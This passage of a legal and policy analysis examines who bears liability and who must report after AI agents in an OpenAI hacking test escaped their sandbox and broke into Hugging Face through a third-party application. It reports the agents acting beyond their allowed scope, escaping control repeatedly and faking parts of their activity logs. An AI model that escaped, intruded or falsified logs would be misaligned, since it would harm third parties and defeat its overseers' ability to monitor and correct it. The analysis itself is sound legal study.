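The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, an attacker with $10,000 could afford nearly 60 attempts, so the attack could be worth paying for even if each attempt had a low chance of success.

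These conditions were easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had their safeguards off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error. The test also measured what an agent can do inside one company's network, so it is better evidence of the danger to a target than of how many tenants leave an application open. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports separate tests in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, so good defences can still make a difference.

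Criminals seem to be using these skills too. In September, according to Martin, nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record rate at which companies were fixing flaws. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, faster and at lower cost. The agency's chief had already warned that AI makes it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

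The NCSC attributes part of the lower cost to cheap open models, which criminals can run without any lab's involvement. These models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That estimate predates the Astra results, and open models may take longer to match the latest jump. But as they improve, more of the danger to tenants and targets will come from people whom a lab's sandbox can't stop.

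AI could also reduce B, the cost of precautions. If an automated tool could do the $100 settings check for $5, checking all 5,000 tenants would cost $25,000. That is less than the $82,000 of expected loss the checks would remove even with the more skilful agents, not counting any protection against criminals. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But a tool that only alerted owners to open endpoints would carry little risk.

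## How courts would divide the loss under present law

On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for what its rogue systems did. LASST was not a victim of the attack, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

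### The suit against OpenAI

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused that access, in violation of section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's main law against hacking. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", a term that covers viruses and similar code.

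Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition. A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. Bot Mutiny reports that the injury LASST claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent explaining the attack to officials, campaigners and the public instead of working on other projects.

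California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association whose staff had spent time opposing an insurer's policy. But the court did not count time that an organisation spends preparing its own lawsuit. OpenAI will probably ask how much of LASST's work was separate from the case, which is awkward for LASST because it exists partly to bring lawsuits.

LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. To show that OpenAI's agents are likely to break out again, it points to other incidents that became public after July, including attacks on Australian government websites and one on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. LASST does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't offer private claimants.

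In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026) that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The word "knowingly" makes such changes less likely, since OpenAI's staff did not know about the July intrusion until it was over. An order requiring a second barrier around every hacking test would do more, but judges are often reluctant to design a company's network. LASST also wants the court to ban "unlawful or unfair business practices". That ban would be broader but would give OpenAI little idea of what to change.

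OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions yet.

Whitmer said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has instead asked OpenAI for computing power to build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The article argues that if an engineer simply misconfigured a sandbox, OpenAI owes "an apology rather than a fund". But a careless mistake would make OpenAI more likely to be held liable in court, because that is what Hugging Face would need to prove in a negligence claim.

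### The defence that California removed

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST cites this section to answer an argument OpenAI might make, that its agents did the hacking and the company did not. The state legislature passed the section as AB 316, the governor signed it in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

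The legislature was mostly anticipating this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) identifies no defendant who had won with it. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

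The law firm Baker Botts describes the new prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The legislature added this provision after TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that judges might otherwise exclude it.

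OpenAI may not argue that its agents acted on their own, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what they did. An agent's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw its actions, so a defendant could use much the same evidence to make the permitted argument. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, says the bill aims to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. But the statute itself protects evidence about foreseeability, and a judge would probably follow the statute. OpenAI would still have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen an escape, because its agents had escaped before.

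Section 1714.46 doesn't restrict Modal or its customer, since neither developed, modified or used the agents. OpenAI can still blame both, but it presumably can't ask a jury to assign a share of the fault to the agents, because an agent is not a person or entity and has no money.

### Why the hacking laws are a poor fit

The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, which under section 502 includes knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also quotes the agents' reasoning, some of which described their actions as "out of scope and unethical".

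That reasoning doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but American law does not treat software as an employee and usually regards it as a tool of whoever uses it. A judge could extend the rule to agents that write down their reasons, but section 1714.46 does not, because it removes a defence and knowledge is part of what LASST must prove.

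The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) presents the same difficulty. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue the violator within two years, normally after losing at least $5,000 within a year. The recoverable loss includes the cost of responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage, which would help Hugging Face. But the Act does not allow suits for the negligent design of software, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

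Schneier asked in August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wrote a program that copied itself from computer to computer to show how weak their security was. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself far more often than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

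Morris appealed against his conviction, arguing that he had not intended to cause any damage. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because the law then in force required only that he intended the unauthorised access. The court left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

Morris released his program on purpose, from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. He designed it to enter computers where he had no account, but he did not expect the damage. OpenAI did not intend the unauthorized access, and its sandbox was supposed to prevent it. The opinion in Morris's case helps OpenAI a great deal because it quotes a Senate report explaining that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

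In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think prosecutors could get around this problem. One part of the CFAA covers someone who "recklessly causes damage", and the three lawyers say it was arguably reckless to run a hacking test with the safeguards off and a link to the outside. But the same sentence of the Act also requires the person to have intentionally accessed the computer. The lawyers also cite a case about a Porsche software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars, but Porsche meant to send that update, so the case doesn't remove the need for intentional access.

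Wilful blindness is a slightly better way to establish knowledge, because a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user's intent is clear. If the user gives a capable agent a vague goal and it breaks into a system, the question is whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act. A case is hardest to prosecute when the agent does something nobody anticipated, unless its operator had disabled safety controls or ignored earlier warnings.

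The US Supreme Court has said that wilful blindness requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid learning it. OpenAI had removed the filters and let a test continue after an alert in June, but its staff investigated the alert and misjudged how serious it was, which looks more like carelessness.

A lab would be in a much worse position if someone had told it to stop. Amazon sued Perplexity because Perplexity's AI browser kept entering customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon withdrew permission. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, relying heavily on that withdrawal, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Nobody gave OpenAI a similar warning, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it.

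President Trump ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but his order did not change what prosecutors must prove.

English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Another offence in the Act covers reckless damage, but only by someone who knows that what they are doing is unauthorised. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. A crime of recklessness would fit what is known about the July incident better than the present offences, though a fine paid to the government would not compensate Hugging Face.

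### Negligence and the problem of financial loss

Negligence requires no intent, so it is the more natural claim against OpenAI. The target must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. It is uncertain which state's law would apply, but California's is a reasonable guide because OpenAI is based there.

California law starts from the rule that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, and there is a strong case that a lab testing agents that can break into computers owes that duty. OpenAI's decision to restart the test on 7 July, soon after agents had taken over its package server, is good evidence of breach. Causation is fairly simple because the attack would not have happened without the test. Hugging Face's overly broad permissions might reduce the damages it could recover, but they would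 not relieve OpenAI of liability.

The hardest part of a negligence claim is the type of loss. Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial harm, meaning harm that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant's body or property, because one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost sales. California's supreme court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property.

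Hugging Face has a better claim than those shops, since the agents entered its own machines. But much of its loss may be the time that staff and outside experts spent finding out what had happened. In 2003 the same court decided Intel's trespass suit against a former employee who had sent its staff mass emails criticizing the company. Intel complained partly about the time employees had spent on the emails. It lost because he had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with how they worked. The case suggests that wasted staff time does not count as damage to a computer, though it was not a negligence case.

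Hugging Face could reply that its machines were damaged as soon as strangers gained administrator control, because no company can safely keep using such a server without checking or rebuilding it. That argument strongly supports recovering the cost of any rebuilding, but gives weaker support for recovering the cost of investigating servers that turned out to be untouched.

California courts sometimes allow a claim for financial loss when the two sides have a special relationship, for example because the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, but the hacking test had nothing to do with that business relationship.

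Hugging Face could therefore lose under both kinds of law. It could recover the cost of its investigation under Section 502 and the CFAA if it proved knowledge or intent, which it probably can't. It has a much better chance of proving carelessness, but negligence law may not cover that cost. Strict liability for labs would not by itself make the cost recoverable. A legislature could solve the problem more directly by letting the victim of a negligent intrusion recover reasonable investigation costs.

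### Does the tenant owe anything to a stranger?

The owner of an open application should secure it for their own sake, but whether they also owe a stranger a duty to do so is a separate legal question. The closest older cases concern keys left in cars. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's supreme court held that a driver who had left the key in her parked car owed no duty to a person injured by the thief's bad driving. She had made theft easier but had no control over how the thief drove.

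The court reached a different result a year later in *Richardson v. Ham*. A construction company had left a bulldozer unlocked on a hill, and some young men started it, couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving. The court decided that the owner had to protect strangers from that risk, because a bulldozer attracts curious people and is more dangerous than a car when an untrained person drives it.

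Open servers are as common as parked cars, but they endanger strangers more directly. Most car thieves want the car itself, and any crash is an accident, whereas someone who takes over a server may want it in order to attack someone else. An owner who knows that the application runs anyone's code and can connect anywhere could easily foresee that use.

Lawyers began to debate this question seriously after February 2000, when a Canadian teenager used hijacked computers, some of them at universities, to knock Yahoo, eBay and other large sites offline. Supporters of a duty to secure computers argued that the owners could have prevented the hijacking and that the attacker could never pay. Opponents worried that the duty would cover millions of people with badly maintained computers, and argued that each owner contributed only a tiny part of an attack. No American appeals court appears to have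 held the owner of a hijacked computer liable to a stranger attacked from it.

The worry about tiny contributions is weaker here, because the agents in July relied heavily on one application. A court could also limit the duty to people who knowingly offer to run strangers' programs. The duty would then cover the developer of a public testing site but not someone whose home computer had a virus. The two-person firm that forgot about its demonstration would be a borderline case, though leaving it open and unwatched for months would count against the firm.

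Even if the tenant owed a duty, the target would need to prove that the tenant broke it. Showing that the tenant accepted programs from the public would not be enough, since some sites exist to do that. Evidence that the tenant let those programs connect to other companies' private networks would be more persuasive. The tenant would also look careless if it let a visitor gain full control through an ordinary, well-known bug, but might not if nobody had discovered the bug before.

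The tenant's best argument concerns causation. Under California's jury instructions, conduct is generally not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have happened without it. The agents could also reach outside addresses through Artifactory, and they downloaded the same large file both that way and through the tenant's application, so the tenant could fairly argue that closing its application would not have prevented that download. This argument is weaker for the source code, which the agents copied through the connection they had made from the tenant's application. The target might therefore recover only part of its loss from the tenant, even if the tenant had clearly been careless.

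### The provider's exposure

A provider can answer most claims by saying that it didn't write the application or open it to the public. California law usually imposes no duty to control someone else's conduct without a special relationship. But the suit over the Capital One breach showed that a provider can't count on an early dismissal. The target could also argue that a loose default setting is the provider's own conduct.

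A compute provider can usefully be compared to a landlord. A California landlord doesn't have to inspect each home for dangerous dogs, but one who actually knows that a tenant keeps a dangerous dog, and has the power to remove it, can be liable if it bites a visitor. If courts treated compute providers the same way, a provider that had received no complaint would usually owe the target nothing for the misuse of a tenant's application, but one that had ignored solid evidence for two days could be liable for the harm done after it should have acted. There is no public evidence that anyone complained to Modal during the attack.

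The provider would also be more exposed to liability if its own isolation failed, because the target could then claim that the provider was careless with something it had built, rather than that it failed to supervise a customer. An unknown flaw would not prove carelessness by itself, but failing to install a published fix might.

Contractual caps on damages bind only the provider's customers, so they matter when the tenant sues the provider, for instance to recover money it had to pay the target. California courts often enforce such caps between businesses in cases of ordinary negligence, but a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

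A provider might also claim immunity under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, but this defense is unlikely to work against the most plausible claims. Section 230 protects companies that give many users access to a computer server from being treated as the publisher of other people's information. A compute platform may well qualify, but the target would be suing over something like default network settings or a slow response to an attack, not over anything the provider had published. Such a claim resembles a 2021 case against Snap, in which a federal appeals court refused to apply section 230 because the claim concerned the design of Snap's app rather than users' posts.

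### Dividing $10 million

Suppose the rule on financial loss does not bar the target's claim, and the target proves that it lost $10 million. The jury finds that the target did nothing wrong and assigns 80 percent of the fault to the lab, 15 percent to the tenant and 5 percent to the provider. The tenant has no money and no insurance, so somebody else has to bear its $1.5 million share.

In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as repair bills, so the target can collect the full $10 million from the lab. Each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. The legislature's analysis of AB 316 says that an injured person's recovery falls by the share of fault assigned to other parties, but this is true only of non-economic losses. Medical bills are economic losses, as is nearly everything a company like Hugging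 Face could claim.

After paying, the lab can seek contribution from the provider. California courts can divide an insolvent defendant's share among those who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The lab and the provider together carry 85 percent of the fault, so the lab bears 80/85 of the insolvent defendant's $1.5 million and the provider bears 5/85. That adds about $1.41 million to the lab's $8 million and about $88,000 to the provider's $500,000.

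Texas makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if it bears more than half the fault, so the lab would owe the full amount and the provider would owe only its own $500,000. Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims, so the target would not recover the tenant's share.

| Rule | Target recovers | Lab finally pays | Provider finally pays | Target goes without |
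|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several (California, economic loss) | $10 million | $9.41 million | $0.59 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several only above half the fault (Texas) | $10 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | Nothing |
| Several only (Florida) | $8.5 million | $8 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

The choice of rule makes little difference to a provider when the lab is rich. If the lab were bankrupt too, or beyond the reach of American courts, the target could collect all $10 million from the provider in California. In Texas or Florida, it could collect at most $500,000, the provider's share of the fault.

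This risk gives a provider in California a reason to settle early. If it pays the target $500,000 and a judge finds that the settlement was made in good faith, the other defendants can't seek contribution from the provider later, and the target's claim against them falls to $9.5 million. The lab would then have to cover the tenant's entire unpaid share.

California's rule seems the fairest of the three as long as the lab can pay, because the target is the only party in the example that did nothing wrong. The rule is much harder to defend when the only solvent defendant is a provider with 5 percent of the fault. The Texas rule handles both situations reasonably well, although the target still cannot recover most of its loss if the lab cannot pay.

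### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. Importers and makers of defective components can also be liable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove.

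Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injuries, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law. The directive would probably not cover an unreleased model in a lab's own test either, because the lab has not put it on the market.

The directive could help a person in Lyon if a commercial agent escaped its user's control and destroyed her family photographs. She would need to show that the agent was defective and caused the loss, but not that the lab had been careless. The lab would owe her no less if the agent had travelled through somebody's open application. The application's owner or the lab's compute provider might also be liable, but only for supplying a defective product or component of its own. A company would not normally be liable under the directive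 just for renting computing power to someone whose program an agent hijacks.

The EU also considered a law that would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI, but the European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### What contracts and insurance can do

Hugging Face may have one claim, for breach of contract, that requires no proof of intent and avoids the rule on financial loss. OpenAI was its customer, and a customer that breaks a contract generally has to pay for the financial harm it causes, even if it was not careless. If OpenAI's agreement prohibited unauthorised access, Hugging Face could argue that the agents put OpenAI in breach. OpenAI could answer that the agents used other people's credentials and were not acting under its account. The agreement might also cap damages at a small sum.

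Most compute providers have acceptable-use terms that forbid customers from attacking other systems. These terms give the provider grounds to suspend a hijacked application, even if its owner is innocent. They seldom help the target of an attack, because the agreements usually state that outsiders have no rights under them. The target would have to persuade the provider to enforce its own terms.

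A provider that rents machines to a lab for hacking tests could demand an indemnity and a promise to carry insurance. The lab's indemnity could be valuable, while one from the insolvent tenant in the $10 million example would be worth nothing. Modal couldn't have demanded these terms from OpenAI in July, because OpenAI's agents arrived through another customer and OpenAI had never asked to use Modal for the test.

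Suppliers of security tools built on AI models are likely to have protected themselves by contract against claims from their customers. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, warns that a company using such a tool "will be fully liable if something goes wrong". He adds that suing the supplier rarely works, because courts tend to enforce the disclaimers in its contract.

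Insurance could cover some of the shortfall. A typical cyber policy pays for the policyholder's own investigation and repairs, and often for claims that others bring against it. A target with such a policy doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the target's claim and sue whoever caused the loss, so a lab could face a lawsuit even if the company its agent attacked would rather not sue.

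The target's lawyers would also have to consider the defendant's insurance. California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts. If a court found that a tenant or a small lab had knowingly broken into someone's computers, the insurer could refuse to pay. Insurance would normally still cover negligence, which gives the target another reason to prefer a negligence claim.

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Cyber policies are separate, but a cyber insurer could adopt a similar exclusion. If it applied to anyone's use of AI, a tenant that had never used AI might lose its cover for an intrusion because the intruder was an agent. A tenant should ask for an exclusion limited to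 its own use of AI.

Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that it could face liability for the actions of its agents. That warning would make it harder for Anthropic to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen such a case. It is not an admission that Anthropic would lose, because companies list many risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

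## Who must detect, stop and report an escaped agent

A court may need years to decide who pays for the July attack. Reporting rules have deadlines of days or weeks and apply whether or not anyone sues. But nearly all of them require reports to a government, so a company under attack from an escaped agent may be told nothing.

### California's test for labs

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

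The statute, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require serious harm. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the second is the developer losing control of the model, but either counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack caused none of these harms.

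The fourth kind occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It counts even if no harm results, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI applied this definition to the July attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the increased risk the hardest part of the definition to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

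Later evidence makes deception much easier to show. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that agents faked parts of their activity logs, behavior that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit. The question of risk is still open. The agents showed that they could carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, one of the routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53. But OpenAI already knew from ordinary tests that its models were good at hacking, and the law offers no method for deciding how much an incident must add to what was already known.

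The state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The best evidence of deception became public later that month, when Wijk and colleagues published their findings.

Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes a lab decide whether a model was deceptive and dangerous before it has to report, although reports are meant to help the government find that out. The lab also has an obvious incentive to decide that no report is due.

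SB 53 does cover unreleased models in another way, by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A lab that ignored an alert could therefore break the law by violating its own framework, even if the escape that followed was not reportable. But the lab writes the framework and can keep its promises vague. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

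#### The attorney general's suit

Without a mandatory report, California had to investigate. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

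OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, or only $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, it is a good argument for mandatory reporting, because the state still lacked details of many incidents four months after the attack.

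### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like Illinois's SB 315, it uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says labs will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law. Victims will not be able to sue under it, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk.

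If the July attack happened again in 2027, a lab would have 12 fewer days to settle whether it met the definition, which would still depend on the same argument about deception and increased risk. The shorter deadline helps only when an incident meets that definition.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

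OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets firmer deadlines, which run from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to make a first report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack by 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen no later than 25 July.

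Commentators dispute whether OpenAI had to report the July incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI did file a report. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and a voluntary code cannot widen it. Herbosch still seems to have the better argument. Copying source code may not be serious harm to property, but Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

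Whether a model has been released could matter more next time, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in July, although the unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. The Commission's guidelines generally treat later versions built from the same initial training run as one model, so some unreleased versions are covered. If an entirely new model escaped during its first hacking test, the lab could argue that it owed no report, even though outsiders would know least about that model.

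A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not formally report its agents' attack on RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv says the EU AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Two months later, Euronews reported that the office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI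 must remain under human direction'* (2026), so the companies' answers may lead to the first real test of its limits.

### What compute providers must report

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large cloud companies, including foreign ones that offer services in the EU. A provider that learns of a significant incident must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect their service.

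An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the provider's service, cost the provider a lot of money or do considerable damage to others. The Commission has set more specific tests for cloud companies, such as a complete outage of more than 30 minutes or a malicious compromise of data connected with the service.

Modal's platform kept running in July, and the agents stayed inside one customer's container, so Modal could argue that only its customer had a security incident. The damage to Hugging Face counts against that argument, but Modal probably did not have to report the attack under the specific tests, even if it was covered and knew about the attack. If the agents had broken through the platform's isolation and altered other customers' files, Modal would clearly have had a duty to report.

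The United States has no equivalent rule in force for most companies. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a rule that CISA has yet to finalise. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, more than a year after the legal deadline. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

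Once the rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Many companies asked CISA to narrow the rule, so the final version may not cover a provider like Modal. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) looks for signs of the final scope in public meetings that CISA held in June.

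In November CISA also released a more detailed form for incident reports, which most companies file voluntarily. On it, companies report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, but those answers wouldn't distinguish a lab's agent from a criminal. A question about signs of an AI agent would be easy to add and could help CISA notice that several companies had encountered the same agent.

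### What tenants must report

Most cloud customers have to report a break-in only if it exposes personal data. A business in California must notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering that an intruder took certain unencrypted personal information. A business that stores such information for another company must tell that company immediately. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority if a breach of personal data puts people at risk.

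Modal's customer ran an application for testing hacking skills, and the application may have held no personal data. If it held none, the customer probably didn't have to notify anyone under these laws, even if the customer knew that agents were using the application to attack Hugging Face.

Regulated tenants have stricter duties. An American bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its operations or is likely to. EU financial firms can have as little as four hours to make a first report after they classify an incident as major. American hospitals have up to 60 days to notify patients whose health information was exposed. These rules protect the firm's own services and customers, so a bank might have nothing to report if an escaped agent used its forgotten demo as a relay.

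### Nobody has to warn a stranger

Suppose an engineer at a lab sees that an escaped agent is running commands in an application on Modal. The general reporting rules don't require the engineer to call Modal, the application's owner or the company that the agent is attacking. If Modal's staff recognise the intruder as a lab's agent, they don't have to call the lab either.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | July 2026 attack |
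|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (labs) | California's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation | Not reportable, according to the office |
| RAISE Act (labs) | New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act (labs) | The AI Office | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably reportable |
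| NIS2 (providers) | National authority, and sometimes customers | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest providers | Probably not reportable |
| CIRCIA (critical infrastructure) | CISA | 72 hours | None yet | Not yet in force |
| Personal data laws (tenants) | Regulators and the people affected | 72 hours to the regulator in the EU; 30 days to residents in California | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for a missed EU notice | Not reportable unless the application held personal data |

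A government that received a report might pass on a warning, but SB 53 does little to encourage this. The law lets the emergency office send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention sending them to the companies at risk. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too. Hugging Face could have done this in July, but it didn't know a frontier lab was responsible.

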